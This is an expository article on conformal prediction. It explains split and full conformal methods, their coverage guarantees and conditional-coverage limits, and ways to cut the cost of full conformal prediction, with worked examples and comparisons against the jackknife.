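# Limits of conformal prediction: computing cost, conservative regions and coverage that varies with the input

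## How conformal prediction turns errors into a guaranteed region

Conformal prediction is a statistical method that builds a set of plausible values around a predictive model's guess. The set contains the true value with at least a probability that the user chose beforehand, such as 90%. The model can be anything that takes the known features of a case and returns a guess, from a straight line fitted to house prices to a neural network that labels photographs. The guarantee holds even if the model fits the data badly, the sample is small, or the data don't follow a particular distribution, such as a bell curve. It only requires the cases to be exchangeable, which means roughly that their order carries no information.

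The method originated at Royal Holloway, University of London, in the late 1990s. *Learning by Transduction* (Gammerman, Vovk and Vapnik, 1998) modified the support-vector machine, Vapnik's classifier, so that each classification came with a measure of the evidence for it. *Transduction with Confidence and Credibility* (Saunders, Gammerman and Vovk, 1999) gave each prediction a confidence value and a "credibility" value, which indicates how far the user can rely on the data behind the prediction. These early versions needed a lot of computing. *Inductive Confidence Machines for Regression* (Papadopoulos, Proedrou and colleagues, 2002) proposed a version that needed much less, which most people now call split conformal prediction. The book *Algorithmic Learning in a Random World* (Vovk, Gammerman and Shafer, 2005) set out the general theory. American statisticians took up the subject later,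 and Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, credit Jing Lei, Larry Wasserman and their colleagues with making it popular in the United States.

### Inputs, outcomes and scores

Suppose a delivery firm wants to predict how many minutes a trip will take. The input, X, is what the firm knows before the van leaves (distance, time of day, type of road). The outcome, Y, is the trip's duration, which the firm learns afterwards. The firm has n pairs of inputs and outcomes from past trips, but only the input for the new trip, number n + 1.

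Conformal prediction returns a prediction region C(Xₙ₊₁), the set of outcomes that count as plausible for the new trip. Here the region is an interval of minutes. For a model that sorts cases into categories it is a list of categories. The user fixes a miscoverage level α, the error rate they are willing to accept, and 1 − α is then the confidence level. The aim is

P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≥ 1 − α.

Conformal prediction needs a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is higher the worse the outcome y fits the model's prediction for x. For numerical outcomes, the usual score is the absolute error |y − f(x)|, where f(x) is the model's prediction. For categories, the user can use the negative of the probability that the model assigns to y, so that unlikely categories get high scores.

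Any score gives the coverage the user asked for, but the choice of score determines the size and shape of the regions. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) calls this choice the most important decision in applying the method. The absolute error, for instance, produces an interval of the same width for every input, which is a poor fit if some trips are far harder to predict than others.

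### The split algorithm

Split conformal prediction works as follows.

1. Divide the labelled cases at random into a training set and a calibration set. Fit the model on the training set alone.
2. Compute the score of each of the n calibration cases, using the fitted model and the true outcomes.
3. Sort these scores from smallest to largest and take the one of rank k = ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉, where the brackets mean rounding up to a whole number. Call it q.
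4. For a new input, include every outcome whose score does not exceed q.

When the score is the absolute error, step 4 gives the interval f(x) ± q, so there is no need to test each possible outcome.

Suppose the firm has nine calibration trips, and the model missed their durations by 0.2, 0.5, 0.7, 1.0, 1.1, 1.4, 1.8, 2.3 and 4.0 minutes. The firm wants 80% confidence, so α = 0.2 and k = ⌈0.8 × 10⌉ = 8. The eighth-smallest error is 2.3 minutes. Every region is therefore the prediction plus or minus 2.3 minutes, and a trip predicted to take 31 minutes gets the interval from 28.7 to 33.3 minutes.

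Eight of the nine calibration errors, or 89%, lie within that margin, although the firm asked for only 80%. The excess comes from the n + 1 in the formula. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the rule is equivalent to requiring the regions to cover a share (1 − α)(1 + 1/n) of the calibration cases. The factor 1 + 1/n compensates for the noise in predicting future errors from a finite calibration set. With 999 calibration cases the required share would be 80.08%, so the correction hardly matters in large samples.

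A small calibration set can make the region useless. If the firm asked for 95% confidence, k would be ⌈9.5⌉ = 10, but there are only nine errors. By convention q is then infinite, so the region is still valid but contains every possible duration. A finite threshold requires n to be at least (1 − α)/α, which means 9 calibration cases for 90% confidence, 19 for 95% and 99 for 99%.

### Exchangeability

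Random variables are exchangeable if their joint distribution stays the same under every reordering. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this, but the condition is weaker than independence. Paul and Schaffer (2024), in *An Introduction to Conformal Inference for Economists*, give the example of drawing from a finite collection without replacement. The draws depend on each other, since the last can be worked out from the rest, but every order is equally likely. A time series with a trend is not exchangeable, because its late values differ systematically from its early ones.

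In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) measured how much coverage drops when test inputs are distributed differently from calibration inputs. They used 1,503 recordings of the noise from aircraft wing sections. They fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter at 90% confidence, tested on the remaining half, and repeated this for 5,000 random splits. Average coverage was 90.2%. They then resampled the test cases so that certain inputs, such as low sound frequencies, came up more often than in calibration. Coverage fell to 82.2%, even though the relation between input and outcome had not changed. Weighting the calibration scores to match the shift brought coverage back to 90.8%, but they knew the right weights because they had created the shift themselves.

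### Why the guarantee holds

The proof uses only the ranks of the scores. Let S₁, …, S₉ be the scores of the nine calibration trips, and let S₁₀ be the score of the new trip at its true duration. The firm cannot compute S₁₀ yet, but the proof does not require knowing its value. We assume for now that no two scores are equal.

The training data included none of these ten trips, so the score function treats them all alike. If the trips are exchangeable, so are their scores. S₁₀ is then equally likely to have any rank from smallest to largest, so the probability that it is among the eight smallest is 8/10.

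This statement is about ten scores, but the firm computed its threshold, the eighth smallest calibration score, from nine. If S₁₀ is at or below the threshold, at most seven calibration scores are smaller than S₁₀, so its rank among the ten is at most eight. If S₁₀ is above the threshold, at least eight calibration scores are smaller, so its rank is nine or ten. S₁₀ is therefore among the eight smallest of the ten exactly when it is at or below the threshold, which is also when the region contains the true duration.

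For general n and α the same reasoning gives a coverage of exactly k/(n + 1). Since k comes from rounding (1 − α)(n + 1) up, and rounding up adds less than one, coverage lies between two bounds:

1 − α ≤ P(Yₙ₊₁ ∈ C(Xₙ₊₁)) ≤ 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

Tibshirani and colleagues trace the lower bound to the 2005 book and the upper bound to a 2018 paper by Lei and colleagues. With nine calibration cases, coverage can be noticeably higher than requested. For example, a user who asks for 75% confidence gets k = ⌈7.5⌉ = 8 and hence 80% coverage.

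When scores tie, the lower bound on coverage still holds, but coverage can exceed the upper bound. If every outcome has the same score, for example, every outcome passes the threshold and coverage is 100%. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that ties raise the upper bound by at most the probability that the new score ties with a calibration score. Breaking ties at random restores the original upper bound.

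The upper bound limits the intervals' coverage, not their width. A model that predicts badly has large calibration errors, so its intervals are wide, but no wider than needed to compensate for those errors.

The proof also shows why calibration needs fresh cases. A model usually fits its training cases better than new ones, so the training errors are too small and the new score would tend to rank above them. The firm could easily make a milder version of this mistake by training two models, keeping the one with the smaller error on the calibration set, and then calibrating on that same set. Angelopoulos and colleagues set an exercise asking why this breaks the guarantee. The firm chose the model for its fit to the nine calibration trips, without using the tenth, so the ten scores are no longer exchangeable.

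### The conformal p-value

The same region has a second description, which turns out to be useful when the user has not settled on one confidence level. For each candidate outcome y, compute the score s(Xₙ₊₁, y) and count how many calibration scores are at least as large. The conformal p-value of y is

p(y) = (1 + number of calibration scores ≥ s(Xₙ₊₁, y)) / (n + 1).

The 1 in the numerator counts the new case itself. A small p-value means y would make the new case stranger than nearly all the old ones. The region at miscoverage level α consists of every outcome y with p(y) > α.

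In the example, a duration 2.0 minutes away from the prediction has two calibration errors at or above it, 2.3 and 4.0. Its p-value is 3/10, which is more than 0.2, so it belongs to the 80% region. A duration 3.0 minutes away has only the 4.0 above it, so its p-value is 2/10, which is not more than 0.2, and it is excluded. Every duration has a p-value of at least 1/10, however far it is from the prediction, so nine cases cannot give a finite region at 95%.

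The p-value tests whether the new case, with y filled in as its outcome, could belong with the others. *Conformal Prediction Through the Lens of Hypothesis Testing* (Tibshirani, Barber and Ramdas, 2026) shows that the region is exactly the set of outcomes for which a permutation test, which compares the data with reshuffled copies of themselves, does not reject the exchangeability of all n + 1 cases. Classical results on tests therefore apply to prediction, and one of them identifies the best possible score. For any given distribution of the data, the method with the smallest regions on average, among all methods that keep their coverage for every exchangeable distribution, is a conformal one whose score is one divided by the probability density of y given the input. That density is unknown in practice, but a good score should approximate its reciprocal.

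The regions are also nested, because lowering the p-value threshold α can only add outcomes. In *A Tutorial on Conformal Prediction*, Shafer and Vovk (2008) use this to assign a confidence level to a single predicted category. Suppose three categories have p-values 0.62, 0.08 and 0.03. At 92% confidence, the region contains only the first category, and at any higher level it also contains the second. A user can therefore state 92% confidence in the first category.

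### What the probability averages over

Shafer and Vovk stress that the probability applies to the procedure, before anyone sees the data. The 80% in the example is therefore not the chance that this particular interval, from 28.7 to 33.3 minutes, is right. In classification, a valid 95% region can even turn out to be certainly wrong, because it contains no category, or certainly right, because it contains every category. Neither result contradicts the 95%, as long as regions are right often enough overall. Because "overall" can mean several things, three kinds of coverage need separate names.

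**Marginal coverage** is the probability that the region contains the outcome, averaged over all inputs and all data sets that the user might have drawn. If each of a thousand firms collects its own nine calibration trips, computes a threshold from them and predicts one new trip, about 800 of the intervals will contain the true duration. The theorem above guarantees only marginal coverage.

**Calibration-conditional coverage** is the coverage a firm gets from its one calibration set, averaged over future inputs. Our firm got a margin of 2.3 minutes from its nine errors and will use it all year. If those nine trips happened to be easy ones, the margin will be too small throughout the year, even though 800 firms in a thousand succeed.

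Angelopoulos and colleagues give the exact distribution of this quantity for split conformal prediction, assuming independent draws and no ties. The coverage of a threshold is the share of all future scores that fall at or below it. When the threshold is the score of rank k among n, this share varies between calibration sets like the k-th smallest of n uniform random numbers between 0 and 1, so it follows a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, here 8 and 2. Its mean is 0.8, as it should be, and its standard deviation is 12 percentage points. About 44% of firms with nine calibration trips therefore get coverage below 80%, and about 20% of all such firms get coverage below 70%.

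The standard deviation of coverage shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of calibration trips, and with 999 trips it is 1.3 points. A user can also guard against an unlucky draw by calibrating at a stricter level. If each firm used its largest error instead of the eighth (4.0 minutes for ours), about 87% of firms would have coverage of at least 80%. These results require independent draws. Exchangeability alone is not enough, because exchangeable scores can be dependent in ways that keep the calibration set's distribution from approaching the true one, however large the set.

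**Input-conditional coverage** is the probability that the region contains the outcome for one fixed input. Suppose the firm knows only whether a trip goes through the city or over a mountain road. Four trips in five are city trips, and the intervals contain the true duration for 90% of them. Mountain trips vary more, and the intervals contain the true duration for only 40% of them. Average coverage is 0.8 × 90% + 0.2 × 40% = 80%, so the marginal guarantee holds even though most intervals for mountain trips are wrong. A larger calibration set would not help, because the firm would only learn more precisely which single margin gives 80% on average.

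With two kinds of road, the firm could calibrate separately on the trips for each kind. That would give group-conditional coverage, which is coverage averaged over the inputs in a named group. Here, each group is a single input. When inputs vary continuously, there are too many to calibrate separately, and any method that guarantees coverage at every input for all distributions must produce regions too large to be useful.

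### Full conformal prediction

Split conformal prediction is simple, but the cases in its calibration set do not help to train the model. Full conformal prediction uses every labelled case for both training and calibration, but it needs a new fit for every candidate outcome. For each candidate y, it adds the pair (Xₙ₊₁, y) to the data, refits the model on all n + 1 cases, computes all n + 1 scores from that model, and keeps y if the score of the added case has rank at most ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. The rank argument still applies because, when y is the true outcome, the model has trained on the new case just as it has on the old ones, provided that the fitting procedure ignores the order of the data. Paul and Schaffer work through an example by hand with ten observations, no inputs, and the sample mean as the model, at 50% confidence. Adding a trial value of 92 moves the mean to 98.11. The region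 excludes 92 because it is 6.11 from the mean, more than the sixth smallest distance among the observations, 5.75. Adding 93 instead moves the mean to 98.21. The region includes 93 because it is 5.21 from the mean, less than the sixth smallest distance, now 5.66. Among whole numbers, the region runs from 93 to 105.

Split conformal prediction is the special case of full conformal prediction in which the score ignores the added pair, and both have the same marginal guarantee. However, the split version's assurance about individual calibration sets does not extend to the full version. For any distribution whose inputs vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues construct a score that makes the regions miss every future outcome for some data sets, and the share of such data sets approaches α as n grows. At 90% confidence, when n is large, nearly one user in ten would have regions that are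 always wrong, although marginal coverage would still be at least 90%. The score is contrived, and ordinary scores may behave well, but the example rules out any guarantee for the data set in hand that holds for every score.

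## Full conformal prediction with ridge regression: refitting the model for every candidate outcome

Full conformal prediction refits the model for every trial outcome y, so the amount of computation depends on how many outcomes the new case might have. The region still consists of every y whose conformal p-value p(y) exceeds α. But the p-value now compares the new case's score with the scores of all n old cases, and those scores also depend on y because each trial outcome changes the model.

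If the outcome is one of three categories, the user fits three models for each new input. If it is a number of minutes, there are infinitely many trial outcomes, and the user can't infer the results for values between those tried without knowing how the fitted model changes with the trial outcome. The user also has to repeat the fits for each new input, because that input is part of the training data. Splitting the data is popular because it needs only one fit for all inputs.

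### Four outcomes by hand

Suppose there are no inputs and the old outcomes are 1, 2, 4 and 5. The model predicts the mean of these four outcomes and the trial outcome y, which is (12 + y)/5. Each outcome's score is its absolute distance from that mean.

A trial value of 6 moves the mean to 3.6 and lies 2.4 away from it. The old outcomes lie 2.6, 1.6, 0.4 and 1.4 away. Only one of them is at least as far from the mean as the trial value, so p(6) = 2/5. A trial value of 7 moves the mean to 3.8 and lies 3.2 away, farther than any old outcome, so p(7) = 1/5. The 80% region therefore contains 6 but not 7.

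The whole p-value function follows from asking, for each old outcome Yᵢ, which trial values leave it at least as far from the mean as y. After multiplying by 5, the condition is

|5Yᵢ − 12 − y| ≥ |4y − 12|.

The two sides are equal at y = Yᵢ and at y = 8 − 5Yᵢ/3, and the condition holds between those two points.

| Old outcome | Trial values that leave it at least as far out |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1 to 19/3 |
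| 2 | 2 to 14/3 |
| 4 | 4/3 to 4 |
| 5 | −1/3 to 5 |

The p-value of y is one plus the number of these intervals that contain y, divided by five. It equals 1 from 2 to 4, where all four intervals overlap. It drops to 4/5 on the stretches from 4/3 to 2 and from 4 to 14/3, to 3/5 out as far as 1 and 5, and to 2/5 out as far as −1/3 and 19/3. Beyond those points it is 1/5. With α = 0.2, the region runs from −1/3 to 19/3. (The same staircase contains the regions for all other confidence levels.)

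Without refitting, the mean would stay at 3, the largest training error would be 2, and the interval would run from 1 to 5. That interval is shorter but has no coverage guarantee, because it relies on training errors alone.

### How ridge regression avoids the refitting

In the example, a simple formula for the mean replaced infinitely many fits. In *Ridge Regression Confidence Machine*, Nouretdinov, Melluish and Vovk (2001) found that a formula can also replace them for ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients. According to the review *Conformal Prediction* (2020), the first attempts to apply conformal prediction to numerical outcomes used ridge regression.

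Ridge regression chooses the coefficients β that minimise

Σ(yᵢ − xᵢᵀβ)² + λ‖β‖²,

where the user fixes the penalty λ ≥ 0 in advance. Ordinary least squares is the case λ = 0. Let X be the matrix whose n + 1 rows are the inputs, the new one last. The fitted values are then H times the column of outcomes, where

H = X(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹Xᵀ.

This matrix depends on the inputs alone, so the trial outcome enters only through the last entry of the outcome column. Each residual is therefore a straight line in y:

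eᵢ(y) = aᵢ + bᵢy,

where the numbers aᵢ are the entries of (I − H)(Y₁, …, Yₙ, 0)ᵀ and the numbers bᵢ are the entries of (I − H)(0, …, 0, 1)ᵀ. One matrix calculation gives them all.

Old case i counts towards the p-value of y when |aᵢ + bᵢy| ≥ |aₙ₊₁ + bₙ₊₁y|. The two sides can only cross where the residuals are equal or are each other's negatives, that is, at

y = (aᵢ − aₙ₊₁)/(bₙ₊₁ − bᵢ) and y = −(aᵢ + aₙ₊₁)/(bₙ₊₁ + bᵢ).

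So the p-value can change at no more than 2n points, and it is constant between neighbouring points. Angelopoulos and colleagues give the same result for least squares, where solving 2n linear equations determines the exact region. The mean of the four outcomes is least squares with a constant input, with bₙ₊₁ = 4/5 and bᵢ = −1/5 for the old cases. The two formulas reproduce the endpoints in the table.

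Each old case's contribution depends on the slopes. If |bᵢ| is smaller than |bₙ₊₁|, the old case counts on an interval between its two crossings. If |bᵢ| is larger, it counts everywhere outside them, because an extreme trial outcome then makes the old case's residual larger in size than the new one's. This happens when the new input is so unusual that the fitted model closely follows its trial outcome. Suppose four old cases with input 1 have outcomes 1, 2, 4 and 5, the new input is 5, and the model is a line through the origin, fitted without a penalty. Raising y by one unit raises the new residual by 4/29 and lowers each old residual by 5/29. The p-value never falls below 3/5, so the 80% region is the whole real line. A ridge penalty above 1 would make the region bounded.

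Counting the old cases separately on each stretch between crossings takes a number of steps proportional to n². A quicker method is to sort the crossings and go through them from left to right, adjusting the count by one whenever an old case starts or stops being counted. Ndiaye and Takeuchi (2021) note in *Root-finding Approaches for Computing Conformal Prediction Set* that this reduces the time to the order of n log n, not including the matrix calculation. The region is exact, so the coverage guarantee still holds.

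The region need not be a single interval. *Conformalized Kernel Ridge Regression* (2016) extends the method to kernel ridge regression, which fits curves instead of lines, and notes that the region can contain isolated points. *libconform v0.1.0* (2019), which describes a Python library, explains that a user who wants an interval can fill the gaps. Filling gaps only adds outcomes, so it cannot reduce coverage. The same paper mentions nearest-neighbour regression as another model that fits the scheme. The method works when the fitted values are weighted sums of the outcomes, with weights that depend only on the inputs.

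A simpler variant uses signed residuals instead of absolute ones and builds the lower and upper ends separately, each with error rate α/2. Each old case then has at most one crossing, (aᵢ − aₙ₊₁)/(bₙ₊₁ − bᵢ), and the ends of the interval are two of the sorted crossings, as in the algorithm in *Beyond Conformal Predictors* (2024). When the model is the mean, the crossings are the old outcomes themselves, so with nine old cases the 80% interval runs from the smallest outcome to the largest. In *Efficiency of conformalized ridge regression* (2014), Burnaev and Vovk analysed this variant under the usual Gaussian assumptions of ridge regression. Its ends differ from those of the classical interval by an amount that shrinks like 1/√n, so the extra protection changes the interval little in large samples.

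That protection matters when the assumptions are wrong. *Hedging predictions in machine learning* compares conformal intervals with Bayesian ones on 1,000 test cases. When the penalty was badly chosen, the conformal intervals became wider but kept their coverage. Bayesian intervals can be misleading if they are built on wrong assumptions.

### Grids, and rounding that keeps the guarantee

Most models have no such formula, so the usual practice is to fit a model for each of M outcomes on a grid, keep the outcomes with large enough p-values, and widen the result by one grid step on each side. This can miss a piece of the region that lies entirely between two grid points. In the four-outcome example, a user who tried only −1 and 7 would reject both and return an empty region, although the true region is more than six units long. A finer grid makes such misses less likely but doesn't rule them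 out, so the coverage theorem no longer applies.

Chen, Chun and Barber (2017), in *Discretized conformal prediction for efficient distribution-free inference*, restored the guarantee by rounding the old outcomes as well as the new one. In their simpler version, the user rounds every outcome to the grid, runs full conformal prediction on the rounded data, and returns all values that round to an accepted grid point. In the other version, for each grid point, the user fits the model to rounded outcomes but computes a margin from the old cases' errors against their unrounded outcomes. The user then keeps the values that lie within this margin of the prediction and round to that grid point.

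With the grid 0, 3, 6 in the example, the old outcomes round to 0, 3, 3 and 6, and their sum is still 12.

- With trial value 0 the mean is 2.4 and the largest true error is 2.6, which gives an interval from −0.2 to 5. Only values below 1.5 round to 0, so the user keeps −0.2 to 1.5.
- With trial value 3 the mean is 3 and the interval runs from 1 to 5, which covers everything that rounds to 3.
- With trial value 6 the mean is 3.6, the interval runs from 1 to 6.2, and the user keeps 4.5 to 6.2.

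Three fits give the region from −0.2 to 6.2, while the exact method gives −0.33 to 6.33. The simpler version accepts all three grid points, and since every value above 4.5 rounds to 6 and every value below 1.5 rounds to 0, it returns the whole real line.

The guarantee still holds because rounding treats all n + 1 cases alike, and the method allows any model, including one fitted to rounded data. If the user fixes the grid beforehand, coverage is at least 1 − α, however coarse the grid. If the grid runs from the smallest to the largest old outcome, the bound drops by 2/(n + 1), the largest possible probability that the new outcome falls outside that range. With 100 old cases, the drop is about two percentage points.

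Chen and colleagues tested these methods on simulated data with 200 features, using the lasso, a linear regression whose penalty sets many coefficients to exactly zero. They set the target coverage at 90% and used grids of 5 to 160 points. The informal grid covered less than 90% when it had few points, especially with 400 old cases, because the errors were then small compared with the grid spacing. Both rounding methods kept their coverage. With 400 cases, rounding only for the model gave much shorter intervals than rounding everything. Rounding acts like noise in the outcomes, which a large sample averages away, so a user with plenty of data needs few fits.

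### Following the p-value function, or searching for its edges

The lasso's fitted coefficients are linear in the trial outcome y as long as the same coefficients stay nonzero and keep their signs. Their slopes change at the values of y where a coefficient enters or leaves the model. In 2019, Jing Lei showed how to find these values and list every point at which the p-value changes. The resulting region is exact and valid if the computer solves each step exactly. But the number of slope changes can grow exponentially in the worst case, and the many matrix inversions can make the calculation unstable.

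Hong and Nasreddine (2026), in *On some practical challenges of conformal prediction*, object that the lasso has no closed-form solution, so any computed region is approximate and may lose its guarantee. For convex problems, where every local minimum is a global one, users who can bound the error of the numerical solution can lower the threshold that old scores must reach by a matching amount. The enlarged region contains the exact one, so it keeps the coverage guarantee. A smaller error tolerance requires more steps and therefore more computing time.

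Ndiaye and Takeuchi look only for the region's two ends. They assume that the region is an interval and that it contains the ordinary prediction from the old data. On each side, they need one trial outcome outside the interval, and then repeatedly halve the distance between an accepted and a rejected value. In the four-outcome example, 3 is inside and 10 is outside. The next trial values are 6.5 (rejected), 4.75, 5.63, 6.06 and 6.28 (all accepted) and 6.39 (rejected). These six fits locate the upper end, 19/3, to within a gap of 0.11, and each further fit halves the gap. For a starting distance D and a precision ε, each end takes about log₂(D/ε) fits. They report that the whole region typically takes about ten fits, and took about 30 in the worst cases they observed.

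On a lasso problem with 814 climate measurements and 73,570 features, following the approximate path and searching for the ends of the interval gave the same average interval length, 0.707, at the strictest tolerance. Path-following took 317 seconds and the search took 21. Split conformal prediction took 1.4 seconds, but its intervals were about 50% longer, averaging 1.054. The search also works for random forests and neural networks, for which nobody can trace the path.

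If the region is an interval, the user can report the rejected values just outside its ends as the endpoints, and the reported interval contains the exact region and keeps its coverage. If the region has several pieces, the search can miss some of them, and then the coverage guarantee no longer holds. It is hard to check whether the region is an interval. Ndiaye and Takeuchi prove a sufficient condition, but verifying it requires finding every point where the scores cross, which is as hard as computing the whole p-value function. Their experiments suggest, but do not prove, that common models usually give intervals.

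They also offer a way to avoid the assumption. The user fits the model at a few trial outcomes, eight in their experiments, and interpolates linearly between the predictions to define a model for every y in between. The residuals are then piecewise linear in y, so the user can list all crossings as for ridge regression. Coverage still holds if the trial points and the interpolation treat all n + 1 cases alike, because the interpolated model is then a valid model for conformal prediction. Choosing the trial points from the old outcomes alone can violate this condition. In their simulations, the regions were nearly identical to those from the full search.

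### Predicting how the model would change

Another approach is to fit the model once and estimate how it would change with a different trial outcome. An influence function gives a first-order estimate by measuring how strongly one data point affects the fitted model. *Approximating Full Conformal Prediction for Neural Network Regression with Gauss-Newton Influence* (Tailor et al., 2025) applies this to a neural network. It replaces the network with a linear approximation around the fitted weights, so that each residual has the form aᵢ + bᵢy and the ridge algorithm can be used. But the estimate assumes that refitting would change the weights only slightly and almost linearly, and the method does not correct for the error if this assumption is wrong. The resulting regions therefore have no finite-sample coverage guarantee.

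Razafindrakoto, Celisse and Lacaille (2026), in *Approximate full-conformal prediction in an RKHS*, add the missing correction for kernel regression with a ridge penalty. (An RKHS, or reproducing kernel Hilbert space, is the set of functions from which such a model chooses.) For squared errors the ridge algorithm already gives the exact region, so the new method is for other losses, such as those that reduce the effect of outliers. The user fits the model with one fixed trial outcome, such as 0, and computes approximate scores S̃ᵢ(y) for all others. A theorem bounds the error of each approximate score by a computable number τᵢ(y). An old case counts whenever it might belong in the count, that is, when

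S̃ᵢ(y) + τᵢ(y) ≥ S̃ₙ₊₁(y) − τₙ₊₁(y).

Every case that counts in the exact method also counts here, so the region contains the exact region and its coverage is at least 1 − α for any sample size. Reversing the signs of the corrections gives a second region that lies inside the exact one. The difference between the two regions is the most the approximation could have added.

The simplest version reuses the fitted model unchanged for every y. It requires a convex loss whose slope never exceeds a constant ρ, and scores that change at a limited rate with the prediction. With absolute errors as scores, the region's excess size is at most 8ρκ²/(λ(n + 1)), where κ² is the largest value the kernel takes when an input is paired with itself. With ρ = κ² = 1, λ = 0.1 and 999 old cases, the excess is at most 0.08 units of the outcome. With λ = 0.01, the bound rises to 0.8, which may be too large.

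A refined version adds an influence function, and for a fixed penalty its excess shrinks like 1/n² instead of 1/n. It requires a loss with a bounded third derivative, and it inverts a matrix with n + 1 rows, which takes time of order n³. In 100 simulations with 200 cases each, this version took 1.41 times as long as a reference method that fits one model using the true outcome, and gave the shortest regions of the four practical methods compared. All had about 90% coverage.

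These guarantees hold for a penalty λ fixed in advance. For users who have no good value in mind, Razafindrakoto and colleagues propose choosing λ on one part of the cases and building the region from the rest, which again requires splitting the data.

### A score without a model

Hong and Nasreddine keep the full method but choose a score that needs no fitting. It is a quadratic polynomial in the inputs and outcomes, with constants set by the user. Let Sᵢ be the sum of case i's features. In the two-sided version, old case i counts towards the p-value of y exactly when

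y² ≤ Yᵢ² + (1 − δ)(Sₙ₊₁ − Sᵢ),

where δ is one of the constants. If the right-hand side is not negative, call its square root aᵢ. The old case then counts for all y between −aᵢ and aᵢ. The region therefore runs from −q to q, where q is the aᵢ of rank ⌈(1 − α)(n + 1)⌉. Sorting n numbers is all the work there is.

Their theorem gives a different lower end for the interval, which does not follow from this inequality. For the outcomes −1, −2, −4 and −5 with δ = 1, the theorem's formula gives an open 80% interval from −1 to 5, which contains none of the four outcomes. The inequality gives an interval from −5 to 5.

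Finite-sample coverage holds if the user fixes δ in advance. The recommended δ, however, is computed from the old outcomes and all the inputs. This treats the new outcome differently from the old ones, so the exchangeability proof no longer applies. In simulations, coverage was still between 90% and 92% at a target of 90%.

The region is centred on zero for every input, so it can be longer than necessary. The simulations used 100 old cases and 3,000 repetitions. When the outcome was the sum of two features plus a little noise, the average length was 6.16, against 2.18 for split conformal prediction with least squares. An interval around zero that ignores the inputs would need a length of about 6.1 to hold 90% of those outcomes. In a second simulation, with a cubic relation, the average lengths were 118.41 and 99.30 respectively. In a third, with an exponential relation and skewed data, the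 quadratic score gave shorter regions, with an average length of 18.17 against 21.78. The method also produces one-sided regions, such as all outcomes below some limit. For these, the constants can be fixed beforehand, so the guarantee holds in full.

### Random and non-convex training

All of these methods require each trial outcome to have a single p-value. Ridge regression with a positive penalty has exactly one solution for each data set, but training a neural network can end in any of many local minima, depending on the starting weights and the order of the cases. Two training runs on the same data with the same y can then give p-values on opposite sides of α. Ndiaye and Takeuchi point out that this leaves the region ill defined. A search by halving also becomes unreliable, because an outcome rejected once might pass on a second try.

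Fixing the random seed makes the p-value the same on every run, but the training may still treat the cases unequally. For example, if the program always processes the new case last, that case may affect the final weights more than the others do. The scores are then not exchangeable, even when the candidate outcome is the true one. Shuffling all n + 1 cases at random before each fit, independently of the data, removes this asymmetry. Coverage of 1 − α then holds on average over both the random choices and the data, although two users with the same data could get different regions.

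A common way to save time is to start each fit from the previous solution. This affects only the speed if the problem is convex and has a single solution. In a neural network, however, the fitted model can depend on which candidate outcomes the search tried earlier. That sequence depends on the old data, so the procedure no longer treats the old cases and the new one the same way.

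## Split conformal prediction and the jackknife+: what is given up for speed

Splitting the data avoids all this refitting, but the intervals are usually longer. Lei, G'Sell and colleagues (2017), in *Distribution-Free Predictive Inference For Regression*, measured the difference on simulated data. They compared full and split conformal prediction with the jackknife, an older method that leaves out one case at a time, and with the classical intervals for linear regression. They used three designs:

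- In design A, the outcome is a linear function of the features plus normal noise.
- In design B, the function is nonlinear and the noise has such heavy tails that its variance is infinite.
- In design C, the function is linear, but the features are correlated and the heavy-tailed noise is larger for some inputs than for others.

The first comparison used 100 cases with 10 features, least squares as the model in every design, and a target coverage of 90%. The table gives average interval lengths over 50 repetitions, with coverage in brackets.

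| Design | Full | Split | Jackknife | Classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.53 (90.4%) | 3.84 (90.5%) | 3.40 (89.2%) | 3.48 (90.0%) |
| B | 6.59 (91.5%) | 7.38 (89.8%) | 6.27 (90.1%) | 8.71 (93.3%) |
| C | 20.61 (90.4%) | 24.88 (89.6%) | 19.23 (89.2%) | 33.90 (94.3%) |

The split intervals were 9%, 12% and 21% longer than the full ones. The full method took roughly a thousand times as long as the jackknife, and the split method was at least as fast as the jackknife.

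With 500 cases, 490 features and ridge regression, the full method no longer had a clear advantage. In design A the average interval lengths were 3.35 for full, 3.38 for split and 3.33 for the jackknife. In designs B and C the split intervals were slightly shorter than the full ones. Coverage was between 89.5% and 90.7% throughout. Compared with the split method, the full method took about 1,100 times as long and the jackknife took seven times as long.

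Lei and colleagues also tried plain least squares on these larger data sets, but they had to omit the split method because 250 training cases can't determine 490 coefficients. In design A the full method's intervals averaged 8.05 in length with 90.3% coverage, while the jackknife's averaged 26.14 with 88.3% coverage. The full method's intervals were probably shorter because they can't extend past the ends of its grid of trial outcomes, whereas the jackknife's can extend far beyond any outcome in the data. A rough calculation suggests that without the grid's limit, the full method's regions would be at least as long as the jackknife's intervals. A user could also cut the jackknife's intervals to the grid's range.

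### Two losses from splitting

The first loss is that the model learns from fewer cases. For least squares with d independent normal features, no intercept and noise of standard deviation σ, a model trained on m cases misses new outcomes with a standard deviation of

σ√(1 + d/(m − d − 1)).

With 10 features, the prediction error is 1.05σ for 100 training cases and 1.12σ for 50. Splitting therefore makes the errors about 6% larger, which accounts for most of the 9% in design A. With 1,000 cases, the same split would make them only 0.5% larger. In the ridge experiment, training on 250 cases gave the same average squared test error in design A as training on 500 (1.009), so splitting did almost no harm. Lei and colleagues prove more generally that if the noise is symmetric and well behaved, an imperfect model makes the interval longer than the best possible one by at most an amount proportional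 to the model's mean squared estimation error, so small errors in the model add little length.

The second loss is that the threshold comes from fewer scores. In the first comparison it was the 46th smallest of 50 scores, so it depended heavily on which cases were in the calibration set. In design A, the reported standard errors imply that the standard deviation of interval length across data sets was 0.58 for the split method and 0.31 for the full method. Some of this variation comes from the random division of the data, so two users with the same data can get different intervals.

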